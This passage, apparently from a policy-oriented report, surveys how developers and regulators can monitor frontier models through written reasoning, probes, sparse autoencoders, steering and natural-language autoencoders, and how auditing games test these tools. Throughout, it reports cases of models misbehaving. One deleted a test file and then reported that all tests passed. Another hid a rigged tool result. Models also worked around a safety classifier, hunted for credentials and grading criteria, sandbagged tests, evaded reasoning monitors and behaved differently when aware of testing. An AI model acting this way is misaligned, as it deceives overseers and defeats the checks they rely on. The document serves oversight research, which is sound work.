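Part of that evidence also depends on the written reasoning. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra may have received fewer because it behaved better or because it wrote less about what it was doing. Tests that count actions avoid this problem. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked planted, off-limits targets in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Those results support OpenAI's decision better, although a model may behave well because it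 recognises a test.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. He concludes that such monitoring has little value in the cases that matter, or soon will. This conclusion goes further than the published results, and he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

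### Does a model have to write its reasoning down?

The main argument for relying on written reasoning is that models need it for hard tasks. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back as input. A harmful plan that takes many steps should therefore leave traces in the text.

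The results for Astra give this argument some support. When a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide that reasoning inside unrelated text.

This reassurance applies only to harmful tasks that are too hard for a model to do without written reasoning, and fewer tasks are now that hard. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Editing a test to make it pass takes few steps, so a capable agent could plausibly do it without writing down why.

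Models are also gaining control over their written reasoning. To measure this, OpenAI gives a model a question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that such control was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that models almost universally failed the test. Six months later, when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

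In March, OpenAI had found that control decreased with further training after the initial stage, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. A regulator who had accepted the March result as a lasting property of reasoning models would have been wrong by September.

A model that can follow a rule about lowercase letters may still be unable to deceive a monitor. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication that summarised OpenAI's later research, models with more control over their reasoning did no better at evading monitors in some tests. The publication also reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. Developers can therefore make their models somewhat easier to monitor if they are willing to pay for the extra computing power on millions of requests.

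### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another model, scores the results. Suppose the grader also reads the payment agent's reasoning and deducts points whenever the agent writes that it will change a test. The agent can avoid the penalty by fixing the code, or by changing the test without mentioning it. If the grader can't distinguish these two cases, training may reinforce either habit.

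For this reason, OpenAI tries not to supervise its models' reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning if developers reward only the outcomes. He says the company hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure over the long term, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it.

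The rule is hard to keep. OpenAI accidentally broke it during some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pachocki describes a more general difficulty, that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning, but training can also affect reasoning indirectly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase a model's control over its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) uses models whose reasoning had become less monitorable after training that compressed it, which can happen without a grader that penalizes the reasoning's content.

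A regulator who wanted to confirm that graders never see the reasoning would need more than a written policy. The most useful materials would be:

- the code that assembles each grader's input, to see whether it removes the reasoning
- stored examples of what graders actually received, which the regulator picks at random from all training runs
- a full list of rewards and penalties, including any for length
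- the origin of model-written training data, since a new model could copy habits from an older one whose reasoning a grader had shaped
- records of accidents, with versions of the model from before and after each one

The regulator could also test the graders. It would replace the reasoning in finished runs with different text, leave the actions and answers unchanged, and have the grader score the runs again. If the grader doesn't receive the reasoning, the scores should change no more than they do when it scores the same run twice. This would catch an honest mistake in any grader the developer handed over, but not a grader the developer failed to disclose.

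Some of this checking may happen soon. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI has promised materials including training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions. Graders' inputs aren't named, so access to them depends largely on whether they count as relevant training data.

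The rule against training on the reasoning may also change. Bakker and Anwar propose a further training stage that rewards mutual information between the model's reasoning and its output, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three of the deliberately degraded models they tested. But reasoning can predict an action accurately and still misstate the motive. If developers adopted the method, regulators would also have to check what the training rewarded, because developers would then be training on the reasoning.

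### What a summary leaves out

OpenAI's users normally see a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) explains that raw reasoning can contain information the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training a rival model. That information also makes the raw text valuable to a regulator. Outsiders are becoming less able to get it without permission. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered protected reasoning 54 percent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent from GPT-6.2 Astra.

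In simulated security tasks run by AISI, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its raw reasoning showed that in some of these cases it had recognised the messages as automated. A summary that left this out could still accurately report that Astra asked for permission, received a reply and continued. Readers would not be able to tell whether Astra had misunderstood the reply or knowingly acted without permission.

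Summaries also hide the form of the reasoning. A summary can be clear even if the original text was garbled. It also may not show that the original was only a line long, which matters because short and empty reasoning accounted for most of Astra's decline. Outsiders who have only summaries can't run their own monitors on the original text, or repeat an experiment like the one on o3, in which researchers edited the reasoning and watched the behaviour change.

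Missing reasoning text can also limit comparisons between models. Apollo found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been the natural comparison, but Apollo didn't have that model's chain of thought.

### What the perplexity data add

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models, which developers usually keep secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open mathematics problems.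 If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the recent model.

OpenAI calculated these perplexity scores by testing base models, which hadn't yet been trained to reason at length, on its own unpublished code, so the scores don't measure how legible a model's written reasoning is. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models appeared during those years, so the way models use written reasoning can change substantially while perplexity stays about the same.

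The data bear indirectly on monitorability. OpenAI had reported twelve days earlier that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing anything down. A falling score is therefore a reason to expect models to do more of their work without writing it down. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

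Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's reasoning monitors. A regulator could treat a drop in perplexity as a reason to repeat the monitorability tests, but couldn't infer the results from it. Comparing developers would be harder still, because they use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. And because OpenAI's test data come from its internal code, an outsider would have to take even the perplexity figure on trust.

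## Examining the model's internal activity

A developer can record a model's activations even when the model writes little or no reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode from the model's training that shows what activations can add. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

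The model never wrote about a grader, although its instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests. Anthropic also ran a tool that turns activations into short descriptions. The descriptions mentioned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, and just after the model deleted the file, they referred to worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The tool calls already prove that the model deleted the file, but if the description tool is reliable, the activations are evidence about what the model took into account when it did so.

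Methods for reading activations differ in how much a researcher has to know beforehand and in how easily someone else can check the result.

### Probes

A probe looks for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. At any one layer, or stage of the model's calculations, the activation for a token is a long list of numbers, h₁ to h_d. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

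score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here b is a constant. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the token or the response.

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to set the weights by averaging the activations for examples with the property and for examples without it, then subtracting the second average from the first. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for deceptive responses and (1, 2) for honest ones. The weights would be the difference, (2, −1). The midpoint between the two averages scores 2.5, which can serve as the threshold. A new response with the activation (3, 2) scores 4, so the probe flags it.

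Getting labeled examples to train a probe is harder than doing the calculations. A common method is to give the model pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and record its activations under each. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains that probes trained this way are meant to detect the intent to lie, not the lie itself.

The best reported results come from an experiment cited by Seth and Sankarapu, in which probes separated honest responses from strategically deceptive ones in realistic scenarios where a model concealed something. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of honest responses, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive ones. Those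 rates apply to responses like the ones in the experiment, and a developer's real traffic may look quite different.

Results on smaller models suggest that deception becomes easier to detect as models improve. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and exceeded 90 percent on versions trained to reason. All of these models are small compared with the ones regulators worry about most.

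Boxo and colleagues also found that models encode deception along many directions in their activations. They repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and looked for another in what was left, finding 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. A developer that removes one "deception direction" therefore can't claim to have removed the model's information about deception.

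Probes can fail by learning something that merely accompanies deception in the training examples. Probes trained on pairs of instructions often flag fiction and role-play, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, so they may partly be detecting creative writing. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors that work on one type of lie often fail on another, especially if a reader couldn't identify the lie from the transcript alone. Some also fail when a statement contains a negation. A probe trained on false statements might well miss the payment agent's true but misleading report that all tests pass.

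In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that testing a deception detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. A model that lies because a researcher told it to is following instructions, so its activations may not resemble those of a model that deceives people for its own reasons. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

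A trained probe takes little compute to run, so a developer can apply it to every task its agents carry out. An outside evaluator could run a probe with access to the activations at a single layer, but to train one, it would also have to record activations on its own examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the properties that researchers choose to look for. With sparse autoencoders, researchers try to list what a model represents without choosing the properties first.

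The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features, such as "Russian text" or "a failed test", than there are numbers in an activation, so the features have to overlap.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model has to represent three features. It could assign them three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activation points in that feature's direction, and a researcher can identify it. If all three are present in equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0) and the researcher can't recover any of them. The arrangement works only if few features are active at once.

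A sparse autoencoder relies on this. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₙ, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, a standard form of the training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Training produces a large dictionary of unnamed directions. To name a direction, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly.

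Anthropic used these features to monitor Mythos Preview during training. It chose features related to cheating, deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress, and regularly sampled training transcripts. It flagged any transcript in which a feature's highest activation would have ranked in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting groups, such as fiction the model had written about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" led them to a run in which the model had searched the file system for its grading criteria and found them.

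The reviewers still had to read the transcript, because a feature's name can suggest more than its activation shows. In another case, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and features related to evasion and secrecy activated as the model planned a workaround. Yet the text descriptions of its activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A developer that reported only that secrecy features had activated would have misled a regulator.

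An autoencoder can also miss a concept. In the run with the deleted test, Anthropic found a feature related to knowing rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader, and it suspects that its autoencoder may have been too small to learn one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists other known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Because of this instability, two competent auditors could produce different dictionaries for the same model.

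Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders on a practical task. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies with similar findings, including one in which autoencoders did worse than a random baseline. They say DeepMind has shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards methods that help with particular problems.

Anthropic still works on autoencoders. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation, though the team asks readers to treat such results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The main argument for continuing is that autoencoders, unlike probes, don't need labelled examples, which a developer can't collect for a problem it hasn't identified.

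The monitoring of Mythos Preview only partly supports this argument. Anthropic added some features because they stood out in transcripts it was already investigating. But it found the rest by taking a prepared list of concepts and comparing pairs of examples with and without each concept, which is much the same work as training a probe.

### Tracing how a model reached an answer

Researchers can also use features to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributed to one particular answer. They estimate the contributions from gradients, so they need white-box access.

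*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used such a graph to investigate a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that Anthropic had secretly rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It told the user 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. According to the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it used the tool, and its reply drew on both this early answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the early answer.

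This is a better explanation than the transcript could provide, because it identifies where the number came from. Text descriptions of the activations mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. However, the graph covers a single answer and can include only features the autoencoder has learned. A regulator can't use it to determine how often Opus 4.6 ignores its tools.

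### Changing an activation to test a cause

A probe can detect an internal quantity that accompanies a behaviour but does not affect it. Researchers test whether the quantity affects the behaviour by changing it and watching what the model does.

In activation patching, researchers take an activation from one run of a model and put it into another. Suppose the payment agent leaves the tests alone when its instructions mention a review and edits them when they don't. A researcher could record an activation from the run that mentions a review and substitute it at the same point in the run that doesn't. If the agent then leaves the tests alone, that activation carries information that affects whether it edits them.

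In steering, researchers add a chosen direction v to the model's activations h as it runs, giving h + αv. A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α suppresses it. Both methods require changing the model's calculations while they happen, which an ordinary interface does not allow.

Anthropic used steering to study how Mythos Preview would behave if it were less aware of being tested. Anthropic obtained one direction by comparing the model's activations on prompts about an agent that recognises a test with those on similar prompts about an agent that doesn't. It derived two more from prompts about monitoring and about agents that behave differently when observed. As a control, it used directions from pairs of prompts unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It then suppressed each direction about as strongly as it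 could without garbling the model's output.

When Anthropic suppressed the test-related directions, Mythos Preview wrote less about being in a test and misbehaved moderately more. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with the suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Anthropic had done the same kind of experiment on Opus 4.6, with similar results.

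These experiments resemble the one in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning, but they change the model's internal activity instead, so they can work even if the model writes nothing about the test. They suggest that ordinary test scores made Mythos Preview look somewhat, but not drastically, better behaved than it was. The estimate depends on how completely the directions capture test awareness. They may miss part of it, or include something else, such as a general wariness of users, which would also explain why cooperation with misuse increased most. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, not the final one.

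Steering results can also be hard to interpret because suppressing a feature and strengthening it can both reduce the same behavior. In one run, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched for them in the memory of a running program. When Anthropic suppressed a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching and used ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the searching also decreased, because the model tended to refuse the task as unsafe. A researcher who had only strengthened the feature might have concluded that it made the model safer.

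Developers can often change what a model does more easily without interpretability methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training often steered models better than these methods did. But prompting is a poor substitute for them when studying test awareness, because telling a model that it isn't being tested could easily make it suspect that it is.

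### Putting activations into words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives a single activation and writes a description of it. Anthropic used one to produce the descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the technique to the public with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim than the training method can justify.

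A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer and a second model, the reconstructor. Researchers train them together as follows:

1. They record an activation from the model they want to study while it processes some text.
2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of that model, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a shortened copy, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.
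4. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reproduction is, and the researchers adjust the reconstructor to bring it closer still.

The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructions explain. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

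This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They found little sign that the two models used a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

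The most convincing result came from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

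OpenAI relied on usage figures and training records to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins. Here, descriptions of the activations suggested where to look, and the training data confirmed the explanation. An outsider with the activations but not the training data would have had only a plausible theory.

Other tools, called "activation oracles," answer a researcher's question about an activation instead of producing an open description. They are convenient, but the question itself can prompt a plausible guess. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian, a "yes" is weaker evidence than an open description that mentions Russian unprompted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent.

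The computing power required limits how much of a run anyone can examine. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each activation requires a description of about 500 tokens, so covering every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Coding agents often produce far more than that, so somebody has to choose which tokens to examine, and a regulator should ask who chose them and how.

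### What the figures on unspoken awareness count

The figures that Apollo Research cites for unspoken and spoken test awareness in Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's automated audits, in which another model acts out scenarios to see whether the model under test misbehaves. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns and had a grader check the resulting descriptions for signs of test awareness.

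Anthropic found no awareness in either the descriptions or the model's text in 83.0 percent of turns. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous, and 7.6 percent showed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarises the system card, breaks down that last group: 6.5 percent of all turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8 percent only in the text, and 0.3 percent in both.

The model therefore wrote about being in a test in about 1.1 percent of turns, and the verbalizer detected awareness in only about a quarter of those. The verbalizer may have missed some cases, or the model may have recognised the test only after the start of the turn. In both cases, the true rate of unspoken awareness could be higher than 6.5 percent.

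The rate also depends heavily on whether turns, conversations or full investigations are counted. Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 28.7 percent of separate conversations, counting a conversation if even one of its many turns showed it. A majority of full investigations, each of which may contain several conversations, showed some internal sign of awareness, though some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation openly. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, and a regulator who saw only one could easily misunderstand it.

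For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of staff using the model for coding. Of roughly 2,700 turns, seven (about 0.3 percent) showed signs of unspoken awareness of being tested. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer was reporting such awareness regardless of context. But ordinary coding has lower stakes than the audit scenarios, and Anthropic notes that false signs might be more common in high-stakes real use.

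Apollo Research also cites a figure of 16 percent from Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders. This figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, appears to come from a single test of destructive behaviour in coding, and uses a different unit from the 6.5 percent for Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the whole transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Under that rule, a false sign of awareness in 1 of every 1,000 descriptions would be enough to count about 5 percent of transcripts. The two figures therefore don't show that Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Mythos Preview.

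The same rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

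Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly. When they used steering to strengthen or suppress test awareness, the measured rate rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, and the rate fell or stayed the same in each, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. These results are fairly good evidence that the measure responds to something connected with test awareness.

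The method can still miss test awareness that the model expresses openly. One evaluation gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In that evaluation, the method detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 openly wrote about being tested. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage showed no awareness.

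Anthropic's probe for evaluation awareness was noisy on Mythos Preview, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. Both tools clearly flagged some of the same transcripts, and Anthropic is more confident about those. Its June 2026 system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 again described significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always verbalise.

### Whether the wording is trustworthy

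Verbalizers' descriptions regularly include made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes in the descriptions. In the run with the deleted test, the grader theme appeared on many tokens, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview represented a grader. There is less support for any exact phrase, such as the one about a penalty.

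These rules come from claims that anyone can check against the text the model was reading, such as the claim that a passage names a king. A claim that the model was worried can't be checked this way. Nobody has shown that the rules work equally well for claims about a model's beliefs or motives, which are the ones a regulator would care about.

One reason to doubt these descriptions is that training rewards them for distinguishing one activation from others, which they can do well while getting an important detail wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions could be matched to the right activation. The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. Against fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give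 50.

For the payment agent, a description might read "edits the test to avoid a penalty". The words "edits", "test" and "penalty" could be enough to identify the activation. If the description were wrong about the agent's motive, the reconstruction might be almost as accurate, but the error would matter a great deal to an investigator. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

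More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims in descriptions of a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their autoencoders improved. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Chen worked with open models, so differences between the models or training methods may explain the disagreement. Chen's alternative method, which trains on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

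*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the tools on auditing tasks, such as identifying whether a hint had misled a model or catching a silent fabrication. Performance on every task improved early in training, but longer training made some results worse. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a verbalizer is good at auditing. The paper's extensions to the method, which can also draw on several layers and positions at once, reduced the number of false claims.

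Researchers can also check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes.

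The steering worked only about half the time, however, and substituting the edited activation directly had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same substitution worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. So when a change has no effect, the description may be wrong, or the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place.

In another experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's internal activity and steered the model to match the edit, it gave odd numbers more often than it did with random steering. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice. But the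 original behaviour depended on small details of the setup and appeared not to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. An outsider checking the result with an ordinary account would probably have failed to reproduce it, even though Anthropic reported it honestly.

### What a developer can say about one model

Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations. For a proprietary model, then, the developer is often the only one that can make the following claims.

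| Method | What it requires | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | This run resembles the runs labelled deceptive | Deception unlike the examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A feature that usually accompanies concealment was active | Concepts the autoencoder never learned |
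| Attribution graph | Features and gradients | These features contributed most to this answer | Other answers, and influences outside the features |
| Patching or steering | The ability to change activations during a run | Changing this quantity changed the behaviour | Effects at another layer or in another direction |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and two trained copies of the model | Descriptions of this passage keep returning to one theme | Anything the descriptions omit, and tokens nobody examined |

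In the case of the deleted test, Anthropic can say that Mythos Preview represented a grader around the time it deleted the file. Anthropic didn't test whether this representation affected the model's actions, so it can't say that the model deleted the file because of the grader. It also studied early versions of the model, so it can't assume that the released version would have the same internal activity.

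It is harder for a developer to support a claim that its payment agent has no hidden objective. Even if it runs every method in the table and finds nothing, the probe might have been trained on the wrong examples, and the autoencoder might have lacked the right feature. As with behavioural tests, finding nothing is useful evidence only if the developer has measured how often its tools detect a hidden objective in models known to have one.

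## Testing interpretability tools before relying on them

Researchers measure how often a tool detects hidden objectives by running auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and auditors who know nothing about the training try to identify it. The first team then reveals the answer, which shows how well the auditors and their tools did.

### Three teams out of four

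Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. It trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored, known as reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model detected this hidden objective.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the data. But if the winning teams had both the tools and the data, their success doesn't show which they needed. The study also introduced a technique that doesn't require looking inside the model, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

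All four teams examined the same model, so the result says little about how often their methods would find a different objective.

### The UK game on deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it conceals what it can do, for example by failing a test of dangerous capabilities on purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models:

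- Cedar answered like a much smaller model on many tests unless its instructions contained a password.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and also overused double negatives.
- Baobab was harmless but had the same habit of double negatives.
- Maple was harmless but sometimes switched languages while reasoning.
- Yew was a small public model that the red team had padded to look larger.

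A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It had the models' weights and a small model it knew to be harmless, but no information about the training. In this first phase it could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes, but it couldn't train the models.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it was also more than 90 percent confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the scoring rules rewarded that.

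The blue team had good evidence against Cedar. Its probes gave Cedar raised deception scores on many tests, more consistently than for any other model. But the team gave the probes little weight because it couldn't establish what they had learned to detect, and it could see that double negatives were setting them off in Baobab and Oak. The team did take one useful precaution, telling each model to underperform and checking whether the probe's scores rose as the test results fell. The scores didn't rise for Oak, so the team disregarded Oak's probe.

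In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models, which means training them further on a few examples. It trained each model it had time for on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's results then improved sharply on several tests, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. However, the harmless Baobab also gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, because fine-tuning can teach a model new skills as well as reveal hidden ones. The team did not get to the hacking exercises, where the same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. In the end, it classified two of the five models correctly.

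Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one blue team and so few models. In an earlier trial game, the red team made only a token effort, and the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models without accusing any harmless ones. The result of such a game depends heavily on how hard the red team tries.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. In one behaviour, similar to the payment agent's, the model responds to impossible programming problems by writing code that satisfies only the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution.

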